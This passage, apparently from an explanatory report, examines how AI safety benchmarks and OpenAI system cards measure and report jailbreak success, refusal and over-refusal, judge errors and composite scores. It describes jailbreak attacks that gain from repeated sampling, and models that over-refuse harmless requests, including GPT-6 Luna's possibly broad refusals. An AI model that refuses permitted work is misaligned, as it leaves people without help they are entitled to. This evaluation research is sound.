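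Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of rate. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which tries many sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an older attack called GCG. They collected one reply per request for GCG. For their own attack they collected 392 (eight from each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the two figures can't establish which attack is better.

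To test the effect of the settings themselves, Chouldechova and colleagues used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of the 49 settings. The average success rate per reply stayed near 20% for nearly all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose as sampling became more random. More randomness made some prompts less likely to succeed and raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a small chance per reply adds up over 49 tries. More random settings therefore made Llama 2 less like E and more like F.

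Simply repeating a request is a strong baseline. One large comparison of 17 attack methods gave each method about 50 tries per request but tried the unaltered request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 tries each on Llama 2 7B, with very random sampling, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. Different judges scored the two sets of results, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage may have come from having more tries.

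Judge errors also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe model will have a measured attack success rate of 1% on one attempt. After 100 attempts, 63% of requests will have at least one flagged reply, assuming the errors are independent. Very random sampling produces odd text that a judge may misclassify, so judge errors could account for some of the 83%.

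Papers often test several versions of one attack and report only the highest success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this maximum is correct for the best single version but doesn't show how the versions complement each other. It proposes also reporting the spread across versions and their combined coverage. If three versions each succeed on 20 of 100 requests, the best version scores 20%, but an attacker who can try all three could succeed on anywhere from 20 to 60 requests.

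The average success rate per attempt is suitable for estimating how many harmful replies a service will produce. If the concern is a persistent attacker who can recognise a usable reply, the suitable measure is the rate of success in at least one of k attempts, provided the report states k. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the rate ambiguously and that their published code often omits the calculation.

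### Combining whole datasets

Suppose the invented test's four kinds of request were four separate benchmarks. A leaderboard could then rank A and B in several ways.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | How a model can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 87.3% | 85.3% | Gain points on any benchmark |
| Mean win rate | 75% | 25% | Overtake other models by any margin |
| Minimum | 60% | 60% | Improve the weakest result |
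| Benchmarks at 80% or above | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Cross the 80% line |
| Benchmarks at 90% or above | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Cross the 90% line |

The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks. Model A wins on three of the four benchmarks here. Its one-point lead on plain harmful requests counts as much as model B's 25-point lead on disguised ones.

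The win rate also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose the leaderboard gains three models that score 70% on disguised requests and do worse than both A and B on the other three benchmarks. A's win rate stays at 75%, but B beats the new models on all four benchmarks, so its win rate rises to 81% and it overtakes A.

Reporting only a model's lowest benchmark score prevents good results from offsetting a bad one, but it ignores improvements on every other benchmark. Threshold grades, such as those of *AILuminate*, are easy to read, but they hide differences within a grade and exaggerate differences at its edge, where 89.9% and 90.0% receive different grades.

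HELM Safety uses the plain mean. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, describe a composite score made from five benchmarks, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- BBQ, multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, scored by accuracy;
- SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam, three sets of harmful prompts;
- XSTest, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts.

Each benchmark makes up a fifth of the composite score, whatever its size. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, and the leaderboard data described on Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page has 995 from AnthropicRedTeam, so one SimpleSafetyTests prompt counts about as much as ten AnthropicRedTeam prompts.

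The composite can still hide a serious failure. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo refused all but one of the requests in SimpleSafetyTests, which asked for an email persuading strangers to send the user money. Failing one prompt in 100 lowers the composite by at most 0.2 points.

A model that refused every prompt would get a composite score of 69%, assuming the judges give full marks for refusing a harmful prompt and none for refusing a harmless one. It would score 100% on each of the three harmful sets, 44% on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are harmful, and 0% on BBQ. XSTest's harmless prompts make up only about 11% of the composite, so over-refusal lowers a model's composite only slightly.

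Equal weights don't give the benchmarks equal influence on the ranking, because models now score close to the maximum on three of them. Kaiyom and colleagues report HarmBench scores for nine models, ranging from 0.451 (Mixtral) to 0.981 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a gap that adds 10.6 points to the difference between those two models' composite scores. If all models scored between 0.95 and 1 on SimpleSafetyTests, that benchmark could add at most one point to the difference between any two models.

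The mean also depends on which version of a benchmark it includes. Kaiyom and colleagues also tested those nine models on HarmBench prompts with an added attack. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.898 to 0.602, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.849 to 0.765. If the composite used the attacked version, GPT-4 Turbo would lose 5.9 points and GPT-4o mini 1.7. HELM, the software framework behind the leaderboard, entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page, so anyone who wants a different composite will probably have to calculate it from the published scores.

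Averaging tests that measure different things can hide a ranking that some of them would reveal. *SSP-Bench* examined the aiXamine leaderboard, whose safety score combines seven tests of refusing harmful requests with two that check replies for harmful language. It compared the leaderboard's ranking with one based on newly generated harmful prompts, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was −0.016 for the combined score and 0.670 for the seven refusal tests alone. The combined score therefore did not help predict which models would handle the new prompts safely, even though the seven refusal tests together did.

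The paper suggests that models which refuse a lot give the language checkers little text to score. That doesn't explain why a refusal, which contains no harmful language, would score badly. The paper also calls the problem a general property of such averages, but its own check on HELM Safety doesn't support this. For ten models, tau was 0.600 for HELM's full composite and 0.511 for its refusal tests alone. The difference amounts to two of the 45 pairs of models, so it's hardly evidence either way.

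### Whether the benchmarks share one ability

A single safety score would be easier to defend if models that did well on one safety benchmark usually did well on the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with eight benchmarks. They used the two-parameter model to estimate a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, and had complete results for 134 of their 192 models. They then applied factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying scores, called factors, that can reproduce the correlations between the eight abilities.

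A single factor fitted badly. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. On a standard index of fit, where 0.95 is the usual minimum, two factors reached 0.88 and three 0.97. A comparison with random data supported three factors in one version and two in another, and the team says it can't cleanly decide between two and three.

| Factor, as the team names it | Benchmarks |
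|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB (harmful requests in unusual styles); OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC (health questions) |

Model scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, which makes the two benchmarks close to interchangeable. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so the models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones. Refusal strictness has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01).

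Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves advise some caution about the names of the factors. *Do-Not-Answer* consists of risky requests, and it's not obvious why it should be grouped with a test of common misconceptions. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks of the eight that the team scored by matching set phrases, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals. Wrong labels in OR-Bench-Hard may also strengthen its negative correlations.

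The shares of variance also depend on which benchmarks the analysis included. Adding three more tests like HarmBench would raise the share explained by one factor without making the models any more alike in other respects.

A plain mean of the eight scores has a similar bias, because the suite has three tests of refusal (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) and only one of over-refusal (OR-Bench-Hard). Suppose a developer makes a model more cautious. Its scores on the three refusal tests rise by 10 points each, its score on OR-Bench-Hard falls by 20 points, and the other four don't change. The mean rises by (30 − 20) / 8 = 1.25 points. Averaging the three refusal scores first, then giving the result the same weight as OR-Bench-Hard, would instead lower this part of the score by 5 points.

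### Several abilities inside HarmBench

Even a single benchmark can combine several abilities. The audit *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* checked this on HarmBench. It fitted statistical models with one or more abilities and compared how well they predicted verdicts left out of the fitting.

| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden verdicts (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One ability, two parameters per item | 0.470 |
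| One ability, plus a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 |
| Two to ten abilities, with no labels given | about 0.28 |
| Three abilities: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 |
| Seven abilities, one for each topic | 0.255 |

The three-ability model's log-loss of 0.258 is most fairly compared with 0.322, the best result for a single ability. The one-ability model that scored 0.470 did worse than an even simpler one-ability model, so its score probably reflects trouble in estimating the parameters as well as the limits of a single ability. A log-loss of 0.322 corresponds to giving the correct verdict a typical probability of 72%, and 0.258 corresponds to 77%. The three-ability model did best on all five random splits of the data.

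Much of this difference comes from the copyright items, which depend partly on memorisation. The ability on direct requests correlates at 0.785 with the ability on contextual requests, but at only 0.451 with the ability on copyright. Without the copyright items, fitting one ability gave a log-loss of 0.293 and fitting two gave 0.278. Two abilities still did better on every split, but the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose by only about one percentage point. A single refusal score therefore loses less information on the remaining 298 items than the full results suggest.

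HarmBench's copyright items also have a large effect on the average. They make up 100 of the 398 items, one of the seven topics and one of the three types of request. A model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score 74.9% averaged over items, 85.7% averaged over topics and 66.7% averaged over types.

Combining different abilities into one measure can make comparisons between developers misleading. The audit matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability and still found 13 items on which the two groups differed more than chance would explain. When it instead matched them on ability separately for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such item remained. It warns that separate matching may also hide real differences between developers, because the audit estimates ability from the same items it then checks.

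The sample of 81 models is small for this kind of statistical analysis, and many of the models are related. Only 21 came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. A different judge or a less strict pass rule might also change the pattern. The audit therefore claims only that one ability is too few to explain these data, not that the true number is three or seven.

### A different benchmark or judge

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas seems to contradict Fonseca Rivera and colleagues on the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Across the audit's 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal (refusing harmless prompts) and harmful compliance (giving unsafe replies to toxic prompts) was close to zero, at −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's over-refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful prompts.

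One unusual model, Airavata, has a large influence on that result. On OR-Bench, it refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts, over three times as many as Llama 3 8B, but gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of the toxic ones. The two published rates have a correlation of about −0.4 across 18 of the other models, and about −0.02 when Airavata is added. With so few models, the −0.4 correlation could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the stronger trade-off in the larger study.

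The studies also used different prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas used the full OR-Bench set, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used its hard subset. A trade-off between avoiding unsafe replies and avoiding needless refusals seems likely in most models, but not inevitable. Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, refused only 0.8% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and gave unsafe replies to 0.16% of the toxic ones.

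A model's over-refusal rate can differ a lot between benchmarks. Airavata's published rate on XSTest is 1.56%, compared with 9.78% for Llama 2 7B, but on OR-Bench Airavata refused about four times as often as Llama 2. A developer who tested only on XSTest would think Airavata had hardly any problem with over-refusal.

The XSTest rates appear to use the wrong denominator. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, and Airavata's published rate of 1.56% would be 3.9 of them. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts only if the researchers divided by all 450 prompts, including the 200 harmful ones. In that case, Airavata refused 7 of the 250 harmless prompts, or 2.8%, and Llama 2 refused 44, or 17.6%. Correcting the rates makes them 1.8 times as high without changing the order of the models on XSTest, which matters when comparing XSTest with OR-Bench.

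Changing the judge had little effect on over-refusal rates. Al Hasan and Biswas had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B label the same replies, and the two judges' results had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with the Llama judge and 1.12% with the Qwen judge. The judges mainly disagreed about replies that gave partial help or added a disclaimer.

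One of the researchers checked 50 of the disagreements by hand and reports agreeing with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. These numbers can't both be right if the judges gave conflicting labels in all 50 cases, because the researcher could agree with at most one judge in each case. The check therefore doesn't show which judge is better.

A judge can also distort a comparison without being less accurate for one model than for another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

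measured attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For one model, it flags 76% of harmful replies and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the other, it flags 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't remove the gap. The team recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

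### Composites with declared weights

Combining scores can still be useful. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* accepts that a composite can rank models by overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes. Someone who must choose one model has to weigh different kinds of faults against each other, and will do so informally if there is no formula.

A composite score can also be useful without measuring a single ability. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and petrol, which don't always rise together, and it is useful because its weights reflect what households spend. Factor analysis gives a good reason not to call an average "the model's safety", but it isn't an objection to a weighted sum of harms whose purpose and weights are public.

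A company that expects determined misuse of its service might give disguised harmful requests half the weight in its average score. A company that answers medical questions for the public might instead give most of the weight to harmless requests.

| Kind of request | Weight, misuse-prone service | Weight, medical service |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 20% | 10% |
| Disguised harmful | 50% | 10% |
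| Ordinary harmless | 10% | 40% |
| Harmless but looks harmful | 20% | 40% |
| Model A's composite | 77.8% | 91.9% |
| Model B's composite | 83.9% | 81.5% |

Both composites are legitimate, and they favour different models. Because B leads by 25 points on disguised requests and A leads by 1, 2 and 30 points on the other kinds, B wins whenever

25 × (weight on disguised) > 1 × (weight on plain) + 2 × (weight on ordinary harmless) + 30 × (weight on harmless but looks harmful)

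A reader who has the four success rates can check this for any set of weights and see whether small changes to the weights alter the ranking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly ask evaluators to report distinct abilities separately, justify the weights in any composite score, and test whether a new benchmark adds anything to the benchmarks already included.

Even with declared weights, a weighted sum lets a model make up for helping with weapons by answering more questions about medicines. An evaluator can prevent this by setting a maximum failure rate for the most serious categories and comparing composite scores only among the models that meet it. Those categories need enough items, because with ten requests, as in each category of *SORRY-Bench*, a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%.

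## What papers and system cards report

Readers can reweight a composite score, or check how far a model beats a trivial policy, only if the necessary figures are published. Researchers who test language models on tasks such as classification often report four figures that would help: the majority-class baseline, an F1 score averaged over the classes, a separate score on a hard split, and a human score on the same items.

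Poliak et al., Yang et al. and Balepur et al. all compared their systems with a baseline that gives a constant or majority answer. Dou et al. reported hard tasks separately and averaged F1 over "yes" and "no" answers. Four papers are too few to show how common these practices are, but each practice took little space to report.

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, gives a constant policy much less credit than ordinary F1 does. On the invented test, refusing everything has an F1 of 0.89 for the "refuse" class but 0 for the "answer" class, because it never answers, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. Models A and B both get 0.92, so macro-F1 clearly separates them from the constant policy but hardly separates them from each other.

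Of the four conventions, safety testers have most visibly adopted the hard split, which appears in OR-Bench and in system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic. The majority baseline is harder to find. The disallowed-content tables in OpenAI's cards for o1, o3, GPT-5.5 Instant and two releases of GPT-5.6 have no row for a model that refuses everything or for human performance.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares models with human scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. The median expert score is 22.1% on problems in virology experiments. On errors in laboratory protocols, the consensus score is 54%, which OpenAI obtained with 19 PhD scientists. A human score on a refusal test would instead measure how often trained reviewers who follow the same policy agree on what counts as an acceptable reply. If they agreed on only 90% of the items, a model that scored 90% might have little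 room to improve.

### OpenAI's three generations of tests

OpenAI has replaced its main refusal tests twice in under two years, so its system cards are useful for studying how a change of test affects the record of scores. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports results on two of the company's own test sets, one "standard" and one "challenging", as well as on toxic conversations from WildChat and the harmless questions from XSTest. The card uses the not_unsafe measure for harmful requests and "not_overrefuse", the share that the model complied with, for harmless ones.

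| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not_unsafe | 0.99 | 1 |
| Standard | not_overrefuse | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Challenging | not_unsafe | 0.713 | 0.92 |
| WildChat | not_unsafe | 0.945 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | not_overrefuse | 0.924 | 0.94 |
| Requests with images | not_unsafe | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Requests with images | not_overrefuse | 0.48 | 0.96 |

GPT-4o and o1 score one point apart on the standard set and 21 points apart on the challenging set. The last two rows are the clearest example in these cards of why over-refusal should be reported next to the safety score. On requests that combine text and images, o1's safety score is three points lower than GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o refused about half of the harmless requests and o1 refused only 4%. Balanced accuracy is therefore 73.5% for GPT-4o and 96% for o1.

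OpenAI kept the two-set format for o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports near-perfect scores for o3 on the standard set, between 0.98 and 1 in every category of harmful request. On the challenging set, o3's scores ranged from 0.82 for threatening hate speech to 1 for self-harm instructions.

In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI wrote that the standard set was relatively saturated and no longer gave a useful signal of incremental change, and announced plans to stop publishing it. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations that resemble real use. They cover several languages, as the standard set did, but most run over many turns.

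For disallowed text content, OpenAI's system cards from 2026 report only the Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. It doesn't say which models' failures it used to choose the cases, so outsiders can't tell which comparisons between models the selection has biased.

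### A year of category scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives scores for seven models. Here are the scores for five of them, using Sol, the largest version, for GPT-5.6. Higher scores are better.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
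| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
| Gore | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
| Sexual | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Sexual, minors | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.938 | 0.973 |

OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks to measure continuing progress, but the table shows almost none after GPT-5.2. The average across categories is 95.3% for GPT-5.2 and 93.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes performance as similar except on gore, and without that category the averages are 96.3% and 96.2%. A single combined score would have hidden both the rise in hate scores and the fall in gore scores.

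The table gives no item counts, but the decimals suggest what they are. All seven models' extremism scores match fractions of 53 (51 out of 53 is 0.962, for example), and all seven gore scores match fractions of 65. If those are the real counts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 2 unsafe replies about extremism and GPT-5.5 gave 4. Even a perfect score on 53 conversations can't rule out a failure rate of up to 5.5% on similar ones.

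Sol's failures on gore would then rise from 13 to 19. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the difference is 9 points with a margin of error of about 15, so it could be chance. Luna, the smallest version of GPT-5.6, had 27 failures, and its drop of 21.5 points is too large to be explained by chance.

OpenAI describes its gore policy as narrow in scope. The policy prohibits graphic or gratuitously gory content, while violent planning falls under another category. The table presents failure rates for both categories in the same way, although a 29% failure rate on gore may worry readers less than a 7% failure rate on violent illicit behaviour.

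Two months later, OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra card that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations. The main metric was now called "safe completion rate", and OpenAI again advised against comparing the scores directly with those in earlier cards.

### What changes when a test changes

Scores for the same model can differ a lot between system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) gave new scores for two models that had appeared in the GPT-5.5 Instant card in May.

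| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant, August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.844 |
| Sexual | 0.857 | 0.888 | 0.806 | 0.836 |

GPT-5.5 Instant went from failing about one hate prompt in six to failing none. OpenAI writes that values may vary "slightly" from those it published at launch, but 17 points is more than a slight change. It also says that policies, graders and datasets evolve over time, but doesn't say which changed here.

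Comparing scores across the two cards would give the wrong direction of change. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982 on hate, which is 1.8 points below the August figure for GPT-5.5 Instant but 15.5 points above the May figure.

Running old and new models on the same version of a test mostly solves this problem. On sexual content, both models scored about three points higher in August than in May, and the gap between them stayed at five points. But on hate, the 7.7-point gap in May had disappeared by August. A change of grader or dataset can therefore alter a comparison even when the developer reruns every model.

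Reruns also take work, and later cards leave out older models. The May card covers GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant, but the August card starts with GPT-5.3 Instant, so the two oldest models have scores only on the May scale.

Over-refusal scores are also hard to compare across system cards. OpenAI gave o1 a not_overrefuse score of 0.93 on the standard set in December 2024 and 0.86 in the o3 card. Taken literally, these scores mean that o1's over-refusal rate doubled from 7% to 14% within five months. The cards don't give enough information to tell how much of the change came from an updated model and how much from an updated test.

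In May 2026, OpenAI also merged its "harassment" test category into "hate" and renamed "violence" to "gore". OpenAI says the renaming did not change the test, but after the merger, scores for harassment and hate can no longer be tracked separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) replaced jailbreak tests based on StrongReject, an academic benchmark, with conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies.

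A developer can replace a saturated headline test without losing the trend by reporting scores on the old and new versions together for one release, as OpenAI did with the standard set and the Production Benchmarks in the GPT-5 system card. Keeping some items and the judge unchanged, and reporting the scores on those items separately, would also allow comparisons across later versions.

### Failure rates in ordinary traffic

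The Production Benchmarks don't measure how often users receive unsafe replies. OpenAI began estimating that separately in the GPT-5.4 card. It took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which means about 47 in 100,000 would.

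For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI switched to reporting failures per 100,000, which is much easier to read, and estimated a rate of 8.6 for violations of the harassment policy. This doesn't show an improvement over GPT-5.4, because OpenAI had changed its method so much that it could not fairly check even the estimates in its previous card.

On the sexual content cases in the Production Benchmarks, which are deliberately hard, Sol failed slightly less often than GPT-5.5 (5.2% compared with 5.6%). But using simulated traffic, OpenAI forecasts that Sol will produce disallowed sexual content 40% more often than GPT-5.5, in 0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%. Sol's failure rate on the hard cases is about 75 times its forecast rate in traffic.

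The forecast also has weaknesses. OpenAI excluded conversations with images and conversations from users who had not allowed it to use their data, and it acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. It tested for changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, which makes false alarms more likely than usual. However, when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared its estimates with the model's actual behaviour, they were typically off by a factor of 1.2, which is smaller than a 40% increase.

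In *GPT-5.6*, a review of the card, the commentator thezvi prefers the traffic figures for most categories, arguing that a jailbreak for hateful statements matters little if such statements are rare in practice. This is sensible for hate speech but works less well for help with weapons. A few skilled attackers might account for most of the danger there and barely affect a rate per 100,000 replies, so rare and severe harms still need a hard test.

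### Figures beside the headline score

To assess a safety score, a reader needs the over-refusal rate, a measure of uncertainty, the number of items and evidence that the judge is accurate. OpenAI's system cards differ in which of the first three they report beside the scores for disallowed text.

| Card | Over-refusal | Uncertainty | Item counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | yes | none | WildChat only, 200 per category |
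| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | one overall figure | none | one category, 30 prompts |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | no | significant changes starred | no |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | no | none for category scores | no |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | no | significance described in the text | no |

The o3 system card gives the number of prompts for only one category, extremist propaganda, where o4-mini scored 0.93 and o3 and o1 both scored 1. OpenAI notes that the category has 30 prompts and that o4-mini correctly refused 28. These counts let readers calculate a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 21% for o4-mini's failure rate, so the model could be fairly safe or perform poorly in this category.

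OpenAI used an exact McNemar test for GPT-5.5 Instant. This test counts only the prompts on which exactly one of two models fails. If the models are equally good, each of these failures is equally likely to come from either model. On the invented test's harmful requests, A alone failed 27 times and B alone failed 9 times. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in a thousand (a p-value of about 0.004).

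The test is a good choice for models that answered the same prompts, but it can't compensate for a small category. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.943 on extremism, down from its predecessor's 1.000, which would be three failures in 53. Three failures by the new model and none by the older one give a p-value of 0.25. The new model would have needed at least six failures, a rate of 11%, for the difference to be starred as significant. OpenAI describes the models as "comparable" wherever the difference isn't significant, so in a category this small, "comparable" models could have quite different failure rates.

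Judge validation is the weakest point. OpenAI reports checks on several of its graders. Humans agreed with the GPT-5 card's factuality grader 75% of the time, and a deception monitor in the o1 card was 92% accurate on a small internal set. But none of the five cards in the table includes, beside its safety scores, a comparable figure for the grader that decides what is unsafe. Such a figure would have been useful after the hate scores changed by up to 17 points.

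The GPT-6 Astra card is better because it again reports over-refusal, in a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 in both. The chart also helps readers interpret the scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that resists jailbreaks well. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

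The second improvement is that the card gives 95% intervals for its results on fixed jailbreak prompts. The widths of these intervals are consistent with roughly 350 to 400 independent prompts per category. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of prompts (3.6% to 8.1%) and Astra refused 97.3% (95.6% to 98.7%).

Chance can't explain that gap, but the choice of prompts explains part of it. OpenAI points out that low scores for earlier GPT models were expected, because it had attacker models write the prompts to break those models. To test whether Astra could resist attacks other than those in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. Separate scores for the two halves would be more informative than the total.

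Anthropic's addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 gives over-refusal rates and margins of error beside its main safety scores, which shows that a developer can report all three.

### Severity times likelihood

Most proposals for better reporting would add a few figures to a table. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* asks for more. Its ten recommendations, drawn from safety engineering and measurement theory, fall into three groups:

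- Coverage: state which risks a benchmark leaves out, search for failures beyond fixed prompts, and include known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.
- Risk: adjust failure rates for how common each kind of request is, justify severity grades, and quantify uncertainty.
- Validity: define what "safety" means and whose values decide it, fix and record versions of models and judges, check tests against real use, and revise them with the people affected.

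A survey of 210 benchmarks found that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds. Almost all (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, but usually through disclaimers.

The central idea is that risk equals severity times likelihood, so a pass rate alone can't measure it. To get closer to likelihood, the survey multiplies a benchmark's non-refusal rate by the share of real requests in that category:

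calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

It applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and prevalences from WildChat. The last two columns give non-refused requests per 100,000.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Recalculated from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 7 |
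| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

The published results for violence and sexual content don't follow from the other columns. They would if the two prevalences were swapped, so the paper probably has a mistake in either the prevalences or the results. Which category has the greatest exposure depends on which of them is wrong. Either way, exposure differs by a factor of several hundred between categories whose refusal rates are all above 80%.

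The formula also counts every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. In the chemistry test by Lee and colleagues, this would overstate GPT-6-Luna's failures twentyfold. Replacing the refusal rate with the harmless response rate would fix this.

For severity, the survey estimates what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized service in a year. It multiplies 3.6 million requests a year by the share that are relevant and adversarial (1%), the failure rate on HarmBench (0.6%), the chance that a failure leads to legal action (0.2%) and average damages of $31,591. The product is about $13,600, which the survey rounds to $10,000.

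The benchmark supplies only one of those five numbers. If the request share, the chance of legal action and the damages were each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the correct figure could be $500 or $370,000. The survey presents its estimate as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and it usefully shows that a failure rate below 1% can still be expensive. It would be a poor basis for ranking models whose failure rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

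In a second example, differences in usage outweighed differences in model behaviour. The survey tested chatbots on conversations with simulated American teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below an acceptable standard in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times as high for Sol. The survey assumed that 59% of the teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude. Dividing each model's burden by its monthly interactions gives a lower figure for Sol (0.34) than for Claude (0.52).

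A public health agency deciding where to intervene first would want the total burden, while a school choosing a chatbot would want the burden per conversation. Both measures depend on grades given by a language model. Its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items, but with so few items the true agreement could be from 59% to 88%.

A developer could report severity without dollar or population estimates by sorting failures into three or four grades, publishing a rule for each, and printing the counts. OpenAI did something similar in words in the GPT-5 card, when it explained that a drop in one sexual content category consisted of low-severity violations. Counts would have shown how many replies that judgement covered.

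Following the recommendation to record versions would take even less work and would help immediately. If OpenAI numbered each version of its dataset, policy and grader, readers could at least see which one had changed between the two hate scores for GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Private tests and published ones

Even with better tables, outsiders couldn't check the scores themselves. The Production Benchmarks are private, so only OpenAI can inspect the labels, rerun the judge or confirm that there are 53 items on extremism. The usual argument for keeping prompts private is that developers soon train on published ones, deliberately or not. Tülu 3's developers found overlaps between public chat logs and safety tests, which supports this argument. OpenAI has another reason for secrecy because it draws on conversations with real users, who may not want them published.

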